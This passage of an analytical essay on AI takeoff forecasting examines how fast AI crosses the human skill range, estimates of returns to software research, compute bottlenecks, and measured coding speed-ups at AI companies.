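| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

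The results range from three years to 49, partly because the measurements start at different skill levels. Chess shows how much the starting point matters, because Elo ratings put all players on one scale. AI Impacts took 800 as a beginner's rating and 2,882, the highest on record, as the top of the human range. If programs had improved evenly over the 49 years, they would have gained about 42 points a year. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1,000 and a strong club player at 1,800. At that even rate, programs would have taken about 25 years to reach the top from the club player's level, and nine years from 2,500, the rating required of a grandmaster.

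Moving the end point changes the measured time much less. Garry Kasparov was rated 2,795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and ending at that rating would shorten the time by only two years. AI Impacts noted that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since the best players learn from them.

The natural starting point for automated research is a typical researcher at an AI company, who is already an expert, so the nine-year figure is a better guide than the 49-year one, if chess is a guide at all. However, even a small gap in skill can take years to cross, and in diabetic retinopathy it took ten. Forecasters also lack good starting dates for some fields. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that took up AI Impacts' question, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs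 passed ordinary people.

A list of completed crossings is also biased toward fast ones, because it leaves out every field in which AI is still within the human range or has not yet reached it, and crossings in those fields are the most likely to be slow.

### The research taste slope

The AI Futures Model measures research taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment they select. Lifland's central estimate in December 2025 was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median one. The model puts the top researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, or roughly the best in a thousand. Its "research taste slope" is the rate at which AI moves up this scale. The AI Futures Project estimated this slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures.

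This replaced a guess in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, which derived the corresponding rate from an estimate of how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The new source gave a slower rate, which the project said accounted for most of the reduction in how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress after research is automated.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published slopes for its three forecasters. The last column below divides 3.1 standard deviations by each slope.

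| Forecaster | Slope | Time from median to top researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 18 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 16 months |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 14 months |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 12 months |

These times assume that the slopes are in standard deviations per year at the current pace of progress. The August update gives no unit, but the project's other figures make this the most plausible. Its median setting in December 2025 was that each doubling of effective compute raises AI's research taste by 0.248 doublings. The climb from median to top is a factor of 3.7 in taste, or 1.9 doublings, so it takes about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, a 200-fold increase. If a slope of 2.1 were per doubling of effective compute, the climb would take only 1.5 doublings, and if it were per tenfold increase, about five doublings. A yearly slope fits if effective compute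 grows about 36-fold a year.

That growth is very fast, but it is consistent with MIRI's estimates of software progress. If effective compute grew tenfold a year instead, crossing the same range would take 2.3 years rather than 18 months. The crossing time depends as much on the assumed growth of effective compute as on the data about human skill.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* separately estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of professional skill, "with huge error bars". The AI Futures Project's figures work out at about 1.35. The estimate from Redwood, an AI safety organisation, is mostly a judgement, so the agreement is only weak support for the AI Futures Project's figures.

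AI Impacts recorded no crossing as fast as 18 months. Some of the difference comes from slower growth in computing power while programmers were working on chess. If their hardware doubled every two years, the 25 years from strong club player to the top contained about 13 doublings, compared with 7.6 in the AI Futures Model. Counting better chess software would raise the 13 further. So even after allowing for compute, in the model AI learns research taste considerably faster than it learned chess. A slope of two or three must come from measures on which AI improved much faster than at board games.

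Preferring recent measures is reasonable because general-purpose models would be the ones acquiring research taste, and chess programs were not general-purpose. But the resulting slope mainly reflects the pace of the past few years, as the time-horizon forecasts do, rather than AI's longer history. It would be lower if a forecaster gave the older games equal weight.

The forecast also needs a starting level, since the slope gives only a rate. Kokotajlo checked this level by intuition. Under his default settings, AI reaches the taste of the median company researcher at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast, which he said "sounds about right". The model then extends the scale past the best human to its next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. This milestone is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, which puts it 9.3 standard deviations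 above the median. Crossing times cover only the first third of that distance. At the published slopes, the rest would take another two to three years without acceleration, but data on human skill cannot show whether the slope holds above the best human.

### From AlphaGo to EfficientZero

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast used the history of games more informally. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how long people would need, without AI's help or more training compute, to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the coder would need no further work, a 25% chance that companies would only have to build new training tasks, which would take about two years, and a 30% chance that the training would also need much more compute, which would take about five years.

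The remaining 30% covered the possibility that the missing skills pose a scientific problem. For example, research might require learning from little data, or companies might need new methods because research decisions are harder to score than code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would take about five years to solve such a problem, with an 80% range of 2 to 15. They expected "years—but not decades" because AI had overcome many similar barriers in the previous ten years. Their example was the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they estimated took about a decade.

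AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 after training on an enormous number of games. EfficientZero, published in 2021, matched people at simple Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The gap between the two was closer to five years than ten, which if anything favours a shorter estimate.

The example is good evidence about only one of the two barriers, data efficiency. EfficientZero needed far less data than its predecessors, which shows that researchers can greatly improve data efficiency within a few years. But both systems in the comparison played games with a score, so neither had to overcome the lack of a reliable score in research, if that is the obstacle. A single success chosen in hindsight is also weak evidence of how often such problems last for decades.

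The forecast assumes that AI does much of the research, which reduces the effect of any error in the estimated years of human research. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, the speed-up grows from fivefold with a superhuman coder to 25-fold with a superhuman AI researcher. If it rises smoothly between the two, it averages about tenfold, so five years of human research would take six months and thirty years would take three years. Decades of human research would therefore turn their fast takeoff into a moderate one, but only if the estimated speed-ups are also right.

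### Time horizons outside coding

Data on how long AI took to cross the human skill range can be decades old, and the crossing time depends on where the range begins. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) avoids having to choose a starting point by comparing how fast one measure, the time horizon, grows in different fields. The study added published results on nine benchmarks to METR's own software tasks.

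METR had to adapt its method because most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. Where results for easy and hard questions were available, METR could estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For other benchmarks, it assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks, which can produce large errors. Many of the human times were also rough. For one set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself and got 24 out of 28 right. For programming puzzles, he relied on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews.

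| Field | Tests | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | METR's own | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competition mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months (Mock AIME about 3) |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
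| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Driving time without human intervention | About 20 months |

The study also drew on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software fixes, and RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and coding but improving at a similar rate. Clumsy tools may be one reason for the lag, since inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper. But they could not easily explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where AI can read a web page's text directly.

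This is fairly good evidence that the fast growth in coding was not specific to METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about work in general. METR pointed out that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that the benchmarks hardly cover. The date when AI research is fully automated will probably depend on the last skills to be automated, which are the most likely to be missing from the benchmarks.

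The time horizon does not work for some tasks, because longer ones are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is of little use to a forecaster. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Research taste may be another such case. A good researcher can sometimes tell within a minute that an experiment is not worth running, and the difficulty of that judgement is unrelated to how long it takes.

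### Why driving was slow

Driving matters to the choice of reference domain because it is the only clearly slow trend in METR's comparison. Ten doublings take two and a half years at the pace of Mock AIME, just over three years at the pace of METR's own tasks, and almost 17 years at the pace of Tesla's driving system.

METR measured driving differently from everything else. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a person has to take over, from a website that collects reports by Tesla owners. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by 0.69, because a system that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of lasting 0.69 times its average time between failures. Owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead. Waymo had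 claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but did not publish the data needed to calculate a trend. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's system up to 2025.

Even a good trend in the 50% horizon would understate how long it takes to automate driving, because a car that succeeds half the time still needs a driver. If a car completes half of its one-hour trips without intervention and failures occur at a constant rate, the average time between failures must rise 69-fold for the car to complete 99% of those trips. That would take about six doublings, or ten years at Tesla's pace. Completing 99.99% would take almost 13 doublings, or 21 years.

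Research rarely requires that kind of reliability. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe companies trying ideas in tiny experiments, then in small ones, and using only those that still work in a large training run. A bad choice usually wastes some computing time, and somebody notices before it does more damage. The long wait for reliable self-driving cars is therefore poor evidence that automated research will take similarly long. But high standards explain only why driving has so far to go, not why the time between interventions doubled so slowly.

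### Five features that could set the pace

Two fields are a good comparison if the same factors determine how fast AI improves in them. Five features seem likely to matter. Automatic scoring lets AI learn from its own attempts without waiting for human judgement, and simulation that needs few resources lets it make many attempts. If rare errors do serious harm, AI has to meet a higher standard. If the goal is fixed, the skills AI learns stay useful. If experiments need scarce compute, AI has fewer chances to learn, and thinking faster does less to speed up the work.

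| Feature | Games | Driving | Competition mathematics | Coding | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Cheap simulation | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Usually | Only for small experiments |
| Costly rare errors | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Mainly in large training runs |
| Fixed goal | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | No |
| Experiments need scarce compute | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes |

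Games differ from AI research on nearly every row of the table. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and get the result of each, whereas an AI that proposes an experiment can't find out whether the idea was good until someone uses the compute to run it. The history of games does support the conclusion that the best human performance is not a natural barrier, because once programs had a score and a simulator, they overtook the champions and kept improving. It doesn't support any particular pace for research, especially since chess and Go programs took decades to reach champion level.

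Competition mathematics is better evidence of how quickly current models can improve when their answers are easy to check. The three-month doubling time on Mock AIME is therefore a reasonable guide to the parts of AI research that have a checkable result, such as speeding up the training of a given model. It is probably too optimistic for choosing a research direction, whose value may not be clear for months.

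Coding is the closest match, and most experiments in AI research consist of code. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over running experiments before choosing them, because examples of code are plentiful and tests can show whether a program works. They suggested training AI's research taste by having it predict the results of experiments before they run, or by giving it only information from six months earlier and asking which breakthroughs would follow. Both methods create a score, which research does not naturally have. If they work, research taste could improve almost as fast as coding. However, research taste also includes thinking of the experiments.

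Scarce compute sets AI research apart from the other four fields. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's description, a company's chips are always busy, because while one team writes code, another team's experiments are running. Faster coding then leaves the company waiting for chips. Scarce compute makes good research taste more valuable, because a company that cannot run more experiments can still run better ones. It also makes taste harder to teach, because teaching it uses some of the same chips.

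Driving shares two features with research: AI can score only part of the work automatically, and simulation leaves out much of what matters. If these features slowed Tesla's progress, AI may also improve slowly at research taste. But the cause may have been particular to cars, such as the small computer that each one carries, in which case Tesla's pace is not evidence about research taste. Five fields are too few to separate these explanations, because driving differs from coding in several ways at once. Forecasters have grounds for treating coding and mathematics as closer matches to research than chess is, but not for ruling out much slower progress in the parts of research that nobody can score.

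### Direct tests of research taste

By 2026 researchers had begun to test AI models' research taste directly, which could eventually make comparisons with games and other fields unnecessary. Baig, Joren and Benton created TASTE, a benchmark of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. In each, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would score 77%.

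Fable 5's score was therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to experienced judgement. The score is based on only 92 comparisons, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 may be barely better than chance, but it is very probably below the human figure. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and researchers can be wrong about which ideas will succeed, so an AI with better judgement than theirs could lose marks for disagreeing with them.

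*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test in which models had to predict which research approaches would prove valuable. Value was measured by how quickly each paper gathered citations, so the test didn't rely on anyone's opinion of a proposal. The models were not superhuman at this. The test has its own bias, because citations depend on fashion and an author's reputation as well as the quality of the idea.

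A third test gave a more impressive result. In August 2026 Halstead reported preliminary findings by P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. The evaluation was not yet public, as one of the forecasters confirmed in the comments on the update by Lifland and colleagues, but it had already affected their forecasts. Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4, and Halstead's figures drew on it too. Halstead also took it as a sign that full automation of coding was nearer, reasoning that if human-level taste is closer than expected, human-level coding should not be far off.

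The results of P-Zero and TASTE seem to conflict, but the tests differ in whether answers can be checked, which matters most for the comparison with games and mathematics. P-Zero's tasks had checkable answers, while for TASTE, Baig and colleagues chose research proposals because evaluations of them are hard to verify. One would expect this pattern if AI acquires research taste quickly where a score exists and slowly where it does not. However, these are only two tests, of different models and different kinds of research, so the difference could have other causes. If the pattern is real, a single slope cannot describe research taste, and the 12 to 18 months in the AI Futures Project's figures would apply to the checkable part.

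## Returns to research effort in different fields of software

A takeoff forecast depends on how fast AI acquires research taste and on how much harder AI research becomes as AI improves. Once AI does all the research, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI can speed up or slow down. To judge which is more likely, forecasters have measured how much software improved in the past when people put more work into it, in fields as different as image recognition and computer chess.

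### What r measures

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If doubling the total research done on a problem cuts the computing power needed for the same result to a quarter, efficiency has doubled twice and r is 2.

Most estimates of r use a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

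Here A is software efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are the ratio λ/β.

If AI does all the research and a company's compute stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1 (meaning λ is larger than β) and falls if r is below 1.

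Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. If r is 2, β is 0.15, and each doubling of efficiency divides the pace by 1.11 because ideas have become harder to find. The extra researchers more than offset this, so the next doubling takes 10% less time. If r is 0.5, β is 0.6, and the pace is divided by 1.52, which the extra researchers only partly offset, so the next doubling takes 23% longer. The table starts both series with a doubling that takes ten weeks.

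| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 10 weeks | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 65 weeks |
| r = 0.5 | 10 weeks | 12.3 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 303 weeks |

If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 101 weeks. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall eventually, and a forecaster also has to guess when.

### Estimates by field

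The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tested this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. The paper converted each version's gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, but fitting Jones's law to 255 data points gave 0.83. The shortcut's estimate was about three times too high because the method works best when both efficiency and effort grow steadily, which they didn't for Stockfish. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for instance, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

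For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They began with a range for r of 0.03 to 37 and narrowed it using that single average.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, so the figure for language models should be about 1.9.

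| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Side of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | About 0.6–1.1 | Probably below |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Unclear |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Probably above |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Probably above |
| Language models, by papers | About 1.9 | Above 1 | Above |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Above |

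(The interval for Stockfish is calculated from its standard error of 0.15. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.)

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. Efficiency in linear programming took more than six years to double, compared with nine months in computer vision. But the figures imply that the number of people publishing on linear programming grew by only about 8% a year, while the number in computer vision nearly doubled each year, so each doubling of effort produced a similar improvement in both fields.

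The two fields with estimated returns most clearly above 1, SAT solvers and language models, have some of the weakest data. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, because hardware doubled about that often and another paper had concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. For language models, counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that came from computer vision.

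Another estimate for language models measures research effort by staff and compute at OpenAI since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, these rates produce an r of about 0.96. The estimate for language models can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how research effort is measured. OpenAI also uses ideas from academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so counting them would raise the estimate.

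Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to Stockfish because Stockfish has the best data. The higher figures are also less trustworthy because the median for computer vision, 1.44, is almost identical to the 1.45 that comes from dividing the growth rates, and that shortcut was badly wrong in the one field where Erdil and colleagues could check it. However, computer vision is much more like modern AI research than a chess engine is. On these data, r could plausibly be above or below 1. Software still looks more favourable than research in general, since Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of only about 0.25 for the whole American economy.

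### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Unlike Epoch AI, Davidson and Houlden considered the computer vision data the best available and started from its r of 1.4. They then adjusted that value for a future in which AI does the research and the supply of chips is fixed.

| Adjustment | Reason | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
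| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to try ideas on | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | The easier ideas will be gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The first multiplication is necessary because their model measures software progress as a number of AI workers. When better training makes each AI more capable, they convert the gain into the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they chose 2. The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found one every 16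 months.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting figure and the downward ones remove 70% of the result, so the final median is close to where it began. This is not reassuring, because the adjustments are so uncertain. Davidson and Houlden used a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The choice of field still matters. Applying the same adjustments to Stockfish gives an r of about 0.7, although several of them were designed for data on training and may not suit a chess engine.

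Their simulation begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would make software progress 8 times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. They conclude that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year with about 60% probability, and more than ten years with about 20% probability.

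At their median settings, the feedback loop contributes little to this. Software first doubles in about 11 days. Because r starts at only 1.2 and keeps falling, it drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings, when the pace has risen by only about 17%. After a year, software has doubled about 26 times, compared with 32 if the initial eightfold speed-up had stayed constant. Since they attribute half of past AI progress to software, those 26 doublings amount to a little over three years of overall progress. In the median case, the initial speed-up therefore matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. The value of r matters much more for the chance of ten years' progress in one year, which requires the acceleration to last.

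### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast also used an r, but derived it from a guess at how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, rather than from any field of software. The AI Futures Project called this a crude estimate in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

A guess about how long research will take implies a value of r, because a workforce of fixed size adds to cumulative effort at a steady rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that all past research amounts to eight years of work by the present staff, and that the next milestone requires software efficiency to double twice. If the staff would need eight more years, cumulative effort doubles once and r is 2. If they would need only four, effort rises by half, or 0.58 doublings, and r is 3.4, so halving the guess makes the implied feedback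 loop much stronger.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that human researchers alone would need about five times as long for each milestone as for the one before: 4 years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach a superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach superintelligence at every cognitive task. But they also expected AI to speed up research by a growing factor, from 5 to 25, 250 and then 2,000. This roughly offsets the growing difficulty, so each step takes four or five months in their median forecast. In the underlying model, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

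The AI Futures Model replaced that guess with a test based on research taste. The test is whether AI's taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, without help from faster coding or extra compute. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling of effective compute raised taste by 0.248 doublings and the research effort needed for further progress by 0.315 doublings. The ratio, 0.79, plays the same role as r and is below 1. If research speed rises only with taste, it doubles about once every four doublings of effective compute. Each doubling of effective compute takes about 5% longer than the last, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before.

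The median case therefore failed the test, but 38% of the simulations passed, and in 17% progress accelerated at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*. Failing did not rule out a fast takeoff, because the full model also includes growing compute and better coding. A commenter who discussed the model with its developers reported that the median simulation with Lifland's settings took five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence.

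For progress to accelerate in the model, AI's research taste would have to improve 27% faster than in the median case. The research taste slopes that Halstead and Kokotajlo adopted in August 2026 are 28% and 43% higher than the one Lifland had been using. If nothing else in the model had changed, Halstead's slope would be just high enough and Kokotajlo's would be comfortably above the threshold. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the taste slope, and three forecasters in the same group disagree about its value.

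### Staff and compute grew together

The main objection to all these estimates is that research staff and computing power grew at the same time, so the past record doesn't show how much of the progress came from staff alone. In a software-driven takeoff, the number of AI researchers would grow but the supply of chips would not. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own estimates, noting that better hardware may have let researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, software would improve more slowly without better hardware.

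If staff get all the credit for the threefold annual gain in software efficiency, OpenAI's growth rates imply an r of about 1.3, and progress accelerates once AI takes over the research. If two-thirds of the credit belongs to compute, as Ho and Whitfill assume, adding researchers without chips is only a third as effective as adding both, and r for labour alone is about 0.3. They note that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including the one for language models. The choice between these assumptions changes r by a factor of four, about as much as the difference between Stockfish and SAT solvers.

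Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to correct for the same problem. They reasoned that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as a leading model's training run. Because leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, companies can't run many more of these experiments than before, so the extra chips can't explain much of the past progress. If they had cut r by two-thirds instead and kept their other adjustments, their median would have been about 0.5 and most of their simulations would have slowed down from the start.

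### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The size of the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and a fixed supply of compute eventually caps the pace of research however many AI researchers there are.

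Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 in one version of their model and −0.10 in the other. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

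The two versions count different inputs. The first counts raw compute, whose price fell sharply relative to wages. The companies bought so much more of it that compute and labour look like good substitutes. The second counts experiments close in size to the training of a leading model. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because leading models kept growing, yet the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them, as one would expect if they had no good alternative.

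Whitfill and Wu find that when the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. When the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is precise enough to settle the question. Both use 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, which meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

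Epoch AI argued that labour and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other in much of the economy, and that AI research is probably similar. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a cap on research speed may be too high to matter for a long time. If labour and experiments start out equally important, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to about fivefold, while 0.83, a value the essay considers, limits it to about 30-fold. The AI Futures Project's 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is wider, from 2-fold to 201-fold.

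Another reply is that better software lets a company run more experiments with the same compute. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this gain because the same algorithm also improves the leading model, and they assume that useful experiments have to keep pace with that model. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Small experiments would have understated the advantage of the transformer, which grew with compute, but nobody knows how typical that is.

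The papers published in autumn 2026 have not resolved this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. It reports that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to leading models, but that it is unclear whether they have to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges the problem but leaves it out of its model.

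Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would separate the effects of labour and compute on research progress, which data from chess engines or computer vision cannot do. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much less those with small budgets discover, or test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. These experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies have enough chips to check the results at full scale.

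## Forecasts based on measured speed-ups at AI companies

AI already speeds up work at the companies that build it. Forecasters can measure that speed-up and extrapolate from it without an analogy to chess or the human brain, because the speed-up is an early stage of what they want to forecast. The speed-up is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe how fast the same engineers would have worked without AI.

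### Why uplift joined the time horizon

When the AI Futures Model still relied only on the time horizon, its threshold for the Automated Coder (AC) changed with the forecasters' impressions. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moved his AC forecast about six months earlier.

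In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift at AI companies and the annual revenue of the leading AI developer as measures. They gave uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of its value at AC and expected it to rise more steadily with effective compute. They acknowledged, however, that the time horizon is easier to measure.

### A forecast from three numbers

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolated uplift minus one, which is the gain from using AI. When uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, for example, the gain doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the gain doubles every *D* months, the wait is

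*D* × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to double about 4.25 times to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts AC in May 2028.

The threshold has a modest effect on this date. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at AC in its median case, but the forecasters lowered this to 20 because the model does not account for the possibility that AI may do coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would delay the date by less than four months. The present uplift has a much larger effect, as the table shows. The table's values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study of developers, and the value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

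| Uplift today | Doublings to 20x | Wait if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2x | 4.25 | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

With a five-month doubling time, AC arrives in autumn 2027 if the survey is right and in spring 2030 if the 1.04 figure is right. So forecasters who agree about the trend and the threshold can differ by two and a half years if they disagree about how much AI helps now.

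The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so that AI eventually does all of them. The gain grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AC approaches. The growth rate of effective compute varies with hiring, chip supply and AI's help with research.

### METR's studies of developers

The best way to measure uplift is to randomize access to AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, yet the developers believed afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster.

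METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the results implied that AI sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) warned in February that these figures were unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably missed many of those AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought it likely that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

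Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That seems right, but it means the only randomised evidence gives little information about the present value and none about how high it might be. As AI gets more useful, fewer developers will agree to work without it, so this kind of study will become harder to run while its results become more important.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own productivity. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3. METR expected speed to overstate value, and it had tentative reasons to doubt even the value estimates, including that its own staff gave lower answers. In METR's first trial, developers had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage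 points.

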